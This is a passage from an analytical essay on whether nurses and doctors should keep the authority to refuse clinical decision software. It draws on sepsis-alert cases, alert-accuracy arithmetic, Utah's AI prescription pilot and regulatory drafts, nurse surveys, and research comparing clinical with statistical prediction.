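# The clinician's authority to refuse in automated medical care, and when that refusal should be trusted

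## What it means for a clinician to refuse, and where automated care leaves room for it

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians scores, alerts, classifications or recommendations about a patient's care. Hospitals use it to flag patients at risk, monitor vital signs through wearable sensors and suggest diagnoses, and some newer systems act before any clinician has looked. A nurse, doctor or pharmacist who thinks the software is wrong about a patient may refuse to follow it. Nurses' unions, hospital managers, software companies and regulators disagree about whether clinicians should keep that power and when a hospital should trust the clinician over the software.

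### A refusal in an emergency department

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes such a disagreement. A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years' experience at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department. While Hart listened to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment is very important. The hospital had a protocol for sepsis, and the charge nurse (the nurse running the shift) told Hart to get the woman into a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

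Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so the routine large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. He said so, but the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

The software only put a flag on a screen. People had written the protocol that tied the flag to fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to follow it, so when he objected he was defying a colleague. Scientific American ends by describing Hart as someone who "rejected a digital verdict", which isn't quite right. The woman may well have had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment because her kidneys could not handle it, so a more accurate alert would not necessarily have helped. His refusal also seems to have succeeded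 only because a physician happened to be within earshot.

This account is Hart's. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case and said only that the hospital sees AI as one of many tools that support its staff's judgment. Without the charge nurse's version or the woman's chart, the story can't establish that Hart was medically right, but it still clearly shows how an alert comes to function as an order.

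### Refusals, overrides and stops

Hart's act was a refusal, which is a clinician's decision not to carry out care that software, or a protocol triggered by software, calls for. An override is a clinician's recorded decision to set aside an output of the software, typically by clicking past a warning. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. In his account, Hart never touches the flag on the screen, so a hospital that counted only overrides could have missed his refusal. A doctor who dismisses forty reminders in a shift has made forty overrides but may not have withheld any care.

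Authority to refuse is a recognised power to make a refusal take effect, at least until someone else has reviewed it. Having the nerve to refuse is not enough. Hart had no evident authority of this kind over the charge nurse's instruction, and the physician's order settled the matter.

Software designers also decide how hard it is for a clinician to override the system. A soft stop is a warning the clinician can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the action and cannot be overridden at the bedside. A prescribing system might use a soft stop for a mild interaction between two drugs and a hard stop for a tenfold overdose. The hard stop protects the patient from a careless doctor, but it also blocks a careful doctor who has an unusual reason for the dose.

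Having a human in the loop means that a person must review or approve what software produces before it takes effect. Companies and officials use the phrase freely, but how much the review achieves depends largely on what that person has the time and information to do.

### How often an alarm is right

Anyone deciding whether to believe an alert would want to know how often such alerts are right. There are several ways to measure this, and they can give very different impressions of the same software. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis.

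| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The software also raises false alarms for 10% of the patients without sepsis, 95 in all. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. So although the software catches most septic patients, a nurse who answers its alarms will find no sepsis about seven times in ten.

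The rarity of the condition explains the gap. Written out:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. If a hospital moves the same software to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the software will raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value will drop to about 7%.

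Accuracy, the figure people quote most readily, is misleading on its own when a condition is rare. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%, and saying that nobody knows. In the invented hospital above, software that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate, because it would be right about 950 patients in 1,000, but it would miss everyone with sepsis.

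Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a centralized monitoring team are false positives. This is one nurse's estimate, and Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously. If the estimate is accurate, the alerts have a positive predictive value of around 50%, which is higher than the invented alarm's. Mitchell's complaint still holds at that rate, because hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, and each false one takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

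When bad orders are rare, a clinician can stop nearly all of them and still be wrong in most refusals. Suppose software prompts 1,000 orders and 20 are wrong. A very good clinician refuses 18 of the 20, but also mistakenly refuses 5% of the 980 sound ones, which is 49. Only 18 of those 67 refusals are correct, about 27%. Whether 49 needless refusals are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. A minute's delay for a second opinion matters less than an hour of untreated infection. As software improves and fewer orders are wrong, a clinician whose skill stays the same will be wrong in a growing share of refusals.

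### What happens before a clinician decides

How much room a clinician has to refuse depends on when they become involved. Regulators have been slow to distinguish autonomous from assistive AI, and slides from the State of Utah list that distinction among the gaps in existing rules. On 24 November 2026, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, posted draft legislation that would fill the gap. The draft has no bill number, and the office describes it as open to change. It is still useful for sorting systems, because its three classes depend on what the software does before a clinician decides. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), published in the physician Azra Bihorac's Nonalgorithmic, sets out the classes.

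An assistive system might write up a visit or propose a diagnosis, but nothing happens to the patient until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". ChatEHR, which lets clinicians at Stanford Medicine query a patient's record, is an assistive system. A clinician who disagrees with its output refuses by not acting on it.

A directive system follows an approved written protocol to carry out a clinical action before a provider reviews it. An example would be software that adjusts a hospital patient's oxygen flow within limits the doctors have written down. A nurse who disagreed would have to reverse a change already under way.

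An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review". The oxygen software would become one if it diagnosed the cause of the patient's breathlessness and chose the treatment without a clinician first checking that patient's case. There may then be nobody who can refuse until the treatment has begun.

Much hangs on "meaningful review". Under the draft, it requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements would not qualify:

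- looking at only some of the outputs
- looking at an output once the patient already has it
- making sure that the software worked, or that no box on a form is blank, and nothing more
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information

The fourth item is surprisingly strict. A clinician who can halt a process that would otherwise continue has the power to refuse, but under this item that would not count as review. The fifth is in effect an admission that a hospital can have a human in the loop on paper without any real check.

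The Henderson case shows a weakness in the scheme, which classifies software without accounting for the pressure that a hospital adds. The sepsis flag Hart received would presumably count as assistive, since it took no clinical action. But a protocol and a charge nurse backed it, so Hart experienced it as an order.

### The Utah prescription pilot

In automated care, Utah has also moved furthest toward dropping the clinician's prior approval, at least for one routine task. On 6 January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the country's first state-approved program in which an AI system legally takes part in medical decisions about renewals. The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, where the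 state waives certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The signed terms, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cover renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The chatbot may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

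A patient pays $4 and chooses from about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If a request needs more attention, the chatbot passes it to a doctor. This system also has hard stops, which block the software itself from dispensing controlled substances.

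The plan reduces physician review in stages. In phase 1, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In phase 2, the software may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, and Doctronic's physicians check the next 1,000 in each group of medicines afterward. After that, the system refers renewals to a clinician only when its rules require it. From phase 2 onward, the pharmacist is the first professional who could object before the patient gets the drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pharmacists keep the authority to escalate any AI-generated refill to a Doctronic physician, and the company must give them a direct way to do so.

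The built-in handover rules can't respond to a worrying blood test if the software never receives it. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted in Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues note that public materials don't show the system can see a patient's laboratory results or physician notes.

Tanner reported on 4 November 2026 that the pilot was still in its initial phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request. The agreement's first twelve-month term ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running on 1 December, so the state has presumably extended the agreement. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the pilot had to reach 250 refills in each of nine drug classes before leaving phase 1. The state now lets each group of medicines advance separately once it reaches 250 refills, if the office approves.

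Progress toward that threshold looks slow. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained company data showing 2,317 requests from January through September, fewer than 600 of them "completed by the AI". That phrase is unclear, but it is very unlikely to mean that no physician was involved. If it refers to the refills that count toward the threshold, at most two of the nine groups could have reached 250 by the end of September.

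Doctronic's physicians sometimes reject the software's recommendations. Over the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and disagreed with about one in eleven, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company has since cited 97% agreement and no adverse events. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the software over a safety concern. Early slides from the State of Utah are more favourable, reporting that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other and that it tended to be overcautious. These figures mostly measure agreement, largely from the company's own doctors, and don't show whether the physicians or the software were right when they disagreed.

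In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the state to suspend its AI prescription pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a clinical reassessment. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, has said that the current arrangement has doctors in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work."

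The state has meanwhile gone beyond renewals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more approvals in October, for pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. One company in the sandbox, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams and gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy initially requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in such pilots. A company can apply to move to weekly review after the fact once physicians and software agree at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases. Long-term operation requires only a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases, plus full review of any adverse event or clinical disagreement. Neither of the later stages would count as meaningful review under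 the standard in the state's own November draft.

Views on whether clinicians should keep the authority to refuse fall roughly into three camps. Some would keep it, because patients differ in ways the software cannot detect and someone has to be able to stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. Others would let software decide wherever it performs better than clinicians, since refusing good advice also harms patients. A third group would stop relying on a human check that seldom catches the software's errors, and would put the effort into testing, monitoring and limits on what the software can do.

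## The case for keeping a clinician who can refuse

Nurses' unions and the professional associations of nurses and doctors want clinicians to keep the power to refuse. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, claims in its *Nurses and Patients’ Bill of Rights* (2024) that clinicians have the right to override AI "when doing so is clinically appropriate", without the threat of discipline or discharge. Its affiliate, the California Nurses Association, has bargained and picketed over AI and backed AB 2575, a state bill to protect clinicians from retaliation when they override software.

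The union's executive director, Bonnie Castillo (2023), explained the union's reasoning to a group of US senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. Castillo argued that algorithms draw on population data, so they don't suit every patient, and that nurses have an ethical and legal duty to adapt care to each patient. Castillo also wanted employers to prove that a system is safe and effective before using it on anyone.

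The American Nurses Association, a professional body, is friendlier to the technology. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the enterprise that includes the association, is enthusiastic about software that picks up early signs of sepsis. But the association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025) describes technologies as "adjunct to, not replacements for, the nurse's knowledge and skill", and the association maintains that nurses must remain the accountable decision-makers.

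Doctors' organisations hold a similar view. In August 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that lists clinical judgment as one of a physician's lasting responsibilities. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, said in a 2024 position paper that AI should complement clinicians' decisions, not supplant them.

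All of these bodies have members whose jobs and standing depend on the answer. That is a reason to examine what their five main arguments prove, though not to dismiss them.

### What the record leaves out

Software can only use what a person or a sensor has recorded. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, because the record doesn't show how patients answer questions or walk. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse who has worked at UC Davis Health for 17 years, described worrying about a patient because of how their skin looked or felt.

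Some of the missing information would be easy to record. Many hospitals use software to score how ill each patient is and calculate how many hours of nursing the ward needs. The software relies on nurses' charting, which they do late on busy shifts. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, quotes Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco. She says she teaches patients about their condition throughout their stay, but the system credits that work only once a discharge is under way.

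In 2023, UC Davis Health began a trial of the BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit. The BioButton is a small sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, and the hospital called it "transformational". Beebe, who is also a union representative, had asked for a formal discussion before it was introduced. Managers told nurses that the device could help detect hemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in the brain) early. Beebe objected that a patient having such a stroke first becomes hard to rouse, slurs their speech or loses their balance, and the BioButton measures none of those things. By the time heart rate and breathing change, she said, "You'd be kind of dying at that point."

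The alerts showed nurses that vital signs had changed but not what had changed, and Beebe often followed them up and found nothing. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe says this was because nurses were identifying the sickest patients much faster than the device was. The hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. These explanations are compatible, but the hospital's is weaker evidence for nurses' judgment, because existing monitoring includes other machines. The hospital settled the matter by running the new device alongside the old monitors and comparing them, so it didn't need any nurse to defy an alert.

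The argument establishes that clinicians often know something relevant that the software doesn't, but not that they know more overall. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Goettl gave an example in which the nurse has incomplete information. A patient has vomited once and has a slightly fast heart rate and a borderline fever. None of these signs is alarming alone, but software that also searches the patient's history might find an old wound infection the patient forgot to mention. The arguments above can't settle how much nurses notice that software misses, but researchers have measured it.

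The gap can also shrink if a nurse types "slurred speech" into the chart, because software that reads notes can use it. So the argument is a strong reason for hospitals to get bedside observations into the decision, but a refusal is only one way to do that.

### Accurate predictions and dangerous advice

A model can predict correctly and still give advice that would kill people. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts the standard example, a project from the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network, whose workings are hard to read, was the most accurate. But another model, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from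 pneumonia.

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pneumonia patients with asthma in the data really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to more than offset the added risk.

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if doctors treated them at home, but only 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, a model trained on the records will correctly learn that patients with asthma die less often. If a hospital then uses the model to send them home, their death rate will rise to 20%.

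The model and the hospital are dealing with different probabilities (the bar means "given"):

- the model estimates P(death | asthma, the care such patients usually received)
- the hospital needs P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they contain no patients with asthma whom doctors treated at home. The usual accuracy test, which checks a model's predictions against patients it hasn't seen, wouldn't help either. The test patients with asthma also received intensive care, so the test would count the model's mistake as a correct prediction. This is an old example, but the difficulty applies to any model that learns from patients whom doctors were already treating.

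I think this is the best of the five arguments against trusting an accuracy figure alone. Someone has to know why the patients in the data did well, and that takes medical knowledge.

The asthma example is weaker as an argument for refusal at the bedside. The researchers found the asthma rule before any hospital had used the model on a patient. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the neural network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had spotted, so they chose a simpler and less accurate model that people could read. A doctor who saw only "low risk" on a screen would probably still have admitted a patient with asthma, because the danger is well known. With a less familiar condition, the doctor might have had no reason to object. The example therefore supports readable models and careful testing at least as much as it supports a clinician's veto.

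### One error, many patients

A doctor with a mistaken belief about sepsis harms some of their own patients, but a faulty model can make the same mistake about every similar patient in every hospital that has bought it. Obermeyer, whose research found racial bias in some algorithms used in patient care, told Scientific American that health systems use algorithms of this kind to screen 100 to 150 million people a year. He pointed out that drugs have to get past a regulator first, whereas AI tools have no single gatekeeper.

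The example nurses raise most is sepsis software. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic, which sells electronic health records. According to Castillo, an outside evaluation found that the model missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings have found better outcomes with the model, and that a newer version performs better.

Clinicians are useful because they don't all make the same mistakes. If a thousand hospitals run one model, its errors are identical everywhere, but the nurses and doctors who use it have had different training and patients, and some will notice that something is wrong. A hospital that removed their power to object would lose the benefit of that variety.

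But a clinician who notices one bad recommendation may not realize that the model is faulty. Suppose a fault affects 1 patient in 500. A nurse who cares for 600 patients a year will see it about once, and may well attribute it to bad luck. A hospital with 30,000 admissions a year will have about 60 cases, but nobody will see the pattern unless clinicians record their refusals and somebody reviews the records together.

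Using the same model in many places also has advantages. A company that finds a fault can correct every copy within days, while a medical school can't retrain every doctor who learned something false. A good model's advice is repeated just as widely as a bad model's. The risk of shared errors is therefore a reason for hospitals to have people who can detect and stop them, but some of those people might work in a central monitoring team.

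### The duty to the patient

Nurses and doctors have duties to each patient and hold licences that a state board can revoke. Software has no licence, and the professional bodies base much of their case on this difference.

The nursing code of ethics requires nurses to intercede whenever a patient's rights or interests are in jeopardy, first with the person involved, then with a manager, and with outside authorities if nobody corrects the problem. Reporting may carry "substantial risk to the nurse", but under the code that doesn't remove the obligation. Nurses also may not delegate the assessment of a patient to any "technology-based interface", and they remain accountable for their practice even when a system fails.

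The code also restricts refusal. A nurse's decision to accept or reject a demand "cannot be arbitrary" and must rest on the nurse's education, knowledge, competence and experience, and on an assessment of the risk to the patient. A separate passage covers refusals on grounds of conscience. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids in Henderson was an ordinary clinical judgment, made for a reason that a colleague could check.

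If a nurse has to answer for what happens to a patient, it would be unfair to deny the nurse the power to stop it. Castillo described how health AI companies and hospitals regularly argue that clinicians are liable for any harm because they had the right to override the software, while also limiting what clinicians can learn about how it works. The AI Now Institute report *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) also found that nurses often have to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for an error. A group of experts convened by the American Nurses Association (2026) listed unclear liability among the main risks of AI in nursing.

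This seems right to me as an argument about fairness, but there are two ways to satisfy it. A hospital could give nurses power to match their responsibility, or lawmakers could move the responsibility to the hospital and the software company. Castillo asked for both. If lawmakers moved the responsibility, nurses would have less need for a veto to protect themselves.

Patients might still want someone at the bedside who puts them before an employer's budget. A licensed clinician has that advantage, but a sense of duty doesn't make anyone right about the dose. A nurse who conscientiously refuses a treatment the patient needs has harmed the patient. The duty of care is as much a reason to follow good advice as to reject bad advice.

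### What a refusal costs, and what it tells others

Refusing usually means arguing with a colleague, phoning a doctor or getting into trouble with a manager. A clinician who refuses anyway probably has a strong reason, so others should take the refusal seriously. Economists call an action like this a costly signal. The unions don't put the argument in these terms, but it depends on their evidence about the consequences of refusing.

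Beebe's best-known case shows how the threat of discipline can deter a clinician from refusing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, reports that an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. So she drew his blood, although doing so could expose him to infection and add to his bill. The test was negative for sepsis.

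UC Davis described the rules differently. It said that it recommends protocols such as the blood test but does not require them, and that a nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. It also said that nurses don't face discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care". The written policy may have been as lenient as the hospital said, but it was of little use to an experienced nurse and union representative if she believed that she couldn't refuse.

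Drawing the blood may have been the right decision even though the test came back negative. Doctors order tests because they are unsure, and many worthwhile tests come back negative. In the invented emergency department described earlier, about seven in ten sepsis alarms were false, yet it might still have been sensible to test all of those patients. Leukemia can produce signs that look like sepsis, but it also weakens the body's defences, which makes a missed infection more dangerous. Beebe was right about the diagnosis, but whether she would have been right to refuse the test depends on how the risk of one blood draw compares with the risk of untreated sepsis.

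At Kaiser Permanente, advice-line nurses, who assess patients by phone, face this pressure through performance scores. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup, in *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), that managers routinely criticise nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call. Pa Vue, who has sat in on performance meetings as a union representative, has seen nurses get lower scores for going against the software's recommendation on professional grounds, or for booking an appointment without consulting a doctor. Vue once lost points for repeating advice to a patient whose symptoms suggested a possible heart problem. For some months in 2024, Kaiser also tested an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice.

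Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance and says people review and oversee the tools in its call centers. The nurses have no proof that patients came to harm. A 2024 public records request to the state regulator turned up no patient complaints about call times, and Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a union steward, had not seen anyone fired over a long call. An advice nurse's contact with the patient ends with the call, so a nurse who goes against the software can't find out whether that was right, and neither the nurse nor Kaiser can learn from the refusal.

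The broadest evidence comes from a National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 registered nurses and union members, conducted from 18 January to 4 March 2024. The survey's percentages refer to different groups, and some later summaries don't clearly distinguish between them.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | They don't trust their employer to put patient safety first when it introduces AI | 60% |
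| Nurses whose employer uses software to score how ill patients are (half of respondents) | Their own assessment doesn't match the software's | 69% |
| Nurses whose employer uses automated reports at shift handover (about 12% of respondents) | The reports don't match their own assessment | 48% |
| Nurses in facilities where devices capture images or sound from patients | They can't change the resulting assessments, such as pain scores | 29% |
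| Nurses in facilities that use scores to predict a patient's outcome or risks | They can't modify the score | 40% |

The respondents came from a union that was already campaigning against these systems, and the announcement gives no response rate, so the figures can't be taken to represent American nurses in general. They also don't show whether the nurse or the software was right when their assessments differed, and nurses have an interest in scores that bring more staff to the ward. The 40% who can't modify a score may still be able to refuse care based on it. A hospital might reasonably keep the software's original score on file to check later how well the software performed, as long as a nurse can set the score aside.

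In an earlier union survey of 1,042 nurses, also reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. Nurses who were prompted this way and could not override the algorithm therefore made up about 7% of everyone surveyed.

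Suppose these accounts are accurate and refusing has serious consequences for the clinician. Each refusal is then stronger evidence that the order is wrong, but clinicians also let through some wrong orders they would otherwise have stopped. In the earlier invented example, a very good clinician stopped 18 of 20 wrong orders, but only about 27% of the refusals were correct. Now suppose the hospital begins to penalise refusals, and the same clinician refuses only when nearly certain, stopping 10 of the wrong orders and 5 sound ones. Two thirds of the refusals are now correct, but 10 wrong orders reach patients instead of 2.

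Beebe was sure of her judgment but drew the blood anyway, so a count of refusals would have missed her objection. A hospital that punishes refusal can trust the few refusals it gets, but it can't assume that clinicians who don't refuse agree. Clinicians quoted by Becker's also warned that colleagues penalised for overriding AI will come to rely on it more.

The personal risk of refusing may also select for clinicians with secure jobs rather than those with strong reasons to refuse. A senior nurse with union support can safely refuse on a weak hunch, while a new nurse on probation may not act on a strong one. Sometimes refusing is the easier choice because it saves the clinician work. Dismissing a reminder takes one click, so a hospital learns almost nothing from it.

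### From objecting to prevailing

A clinician might have at least three powers: to speak up, to hold up the treatment until somebody else reviews it, or to have the final say. The five arguments make a good case for the first and a fair case for the second. Justifying the third would also require showing that when clinicians and software disagree, clinicians are right often enough, or their mistakes are mild enough, for patients to do better if the clinician has the final say. The arguments are mostly about ways software can fail, with very little about how often clinicians fail.

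The professional bodies are often vague about which power they want. Castillo asked for the third, a right for nurses to determine staffing and patient care on their professional judgment. The union's bill of rights is less clear, because it protects an override only when it is "clinically appropriate". If that means the nurse turned out to be right, nurses won't know whether they are protected until afterward, and many will keep quiet. If it means the refusal was reasonable at the time, the right will cover some refusals that were wrong, and the hospital will still need a way to catch those before they hurt anyone.

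The argument from the missing record comes closest to showing that an objection should win, but only in some cases. Hart could point to a dialysis catheter, which anyone could check in seconds, and explain why it made a large volume of fluid dangerous. Beebe could also name a fact, the leukemia, but it gave reasons both for and against the blood test. A bad feeling about a patient is harder still to weigh. It may be a very good reason to look again, but a colleague can't tell from it which treatment to withhold.

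Nurses at Keck Medicine of USC, a Los Angeles health system, prepared to picket after the hospital brought in software to score how much care each patient needed. Hwang reports that managers then issued a memo giving only registered nurses the final say over nursing hours. This was probably easier to concede than a final say over treatment, because overestimating a patient's needs uses some extra staff time, while a patient may die if a nurse wrongly rejects a sepsis alert.

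Even a rule that the clinician always overrules the software would leave many disputes open, because clinicians disagree with one another. In Henderson, the charge nurse who ordered the fluids had a licence and a duty to the patient, just as Hart did. UC Davis treats calling the physician as the way for a nurse to act when she disagrees with an alert, but Beebe found the need for a physician's approval an obstacle. Her dispute with the hospital began with the software, but it was about how much authority a nurse should have without a doctor.

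## The case for letting software decide where it performs better

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared clinicians' judgments with predictions from formulas that use the same facts about the patient, and the clinicians have not done well.

### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, a trained person weighs the facts and makes a judgment. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. The rule can be as simple as adding up points. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods at predicting outcomes such as who would break parole or recover from a psychosis. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

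By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the subject in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, researchers had made nearly 100 such comparisons, with much the same result. In one, Lewis Goldberg gave clinicians the personality-test scores of psychiatric patients and asked them to tell neurosis from psychosis. The clinicians were right 62% of the time on average, and the best was right 67% of the time. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

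A simple rule like that does better than clinicians largely because it is consistent. A clinician may read the same scores differently from one day to the next. Clinicians also often don't find out what happened to a patient, so they have little chance to learn which signs they overrate.

William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The average advantage is modest, but similar accuracy is only a weak argument for relying on clinicians, because a rule costs almost nothing to run.

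### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to have shown up in the data. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed in Henderson looks like this kind of exception.

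A broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula because it is unmistakable and almost certainly determines the outcome. Most exceptions that clinicians claim are much less clear. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described a small study by Leli and Filskov (1984), who asked clinicians to identify progressive brain damage from intelligence test results. Some of the clinicians also saw the result of a statistical rule and could choose whether to follow it.

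| | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule's answer in view |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced clinicians | 63% | 68% |
| Experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |
| The rule alone | 83% | |

Seeing the rule's answer helped both groups, but both would have done even better by copying it. From results like these, Dawes and his co-authors concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. They advised departing from it rarely, and for reasons about as strong as a broken leg.

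### When corrections do more harm than good

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, has extended the argument to large language models, the software behind chatbots. In the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), he, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a medical history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, a doctor who stays involved to correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

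Two of the four, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, have business interests in the answer. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and that Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. They stand to gain if regulators let AI treat patients without a doctor, much as union members gain from rules that keep nurses in charge.

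Having a doctor review the software's recommendations can make the results worse. For example, a hypothetical doctor might review 1,000 recommendations, catch half of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 2% of the right ones.

| Software's accuracy | Errors with no doctor | Errors the doctor catches | Errors the doctor adds | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
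| 99% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The doctor is equally skilled in both rows, but she removes about a third of the errors with the weaker software and more than doubles the number of errors with the better software. Emanuel made the same point in an interview, Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), with the example of software that is right 99.9% of the time.

The result depends on how freely the doctor intervenes. If she overturned only 1 in 1,000 sound recommendations and caught 3 of the 10 bad ones, she would reduce the errors from 10 to about 8. So the arithmetic is a much stronger argument against routine second-guessing than against a veto that clinicians seldom use. The total also gives every error equal weight, though some do more harm than others.

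The essay relies heavily on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) for evidence that real people behave like the doctor in the table. The paper pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in standard deviations so that studies using different scales can be compared (about 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect). Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Across all the experiments, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64.

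In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw the AI's answer, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

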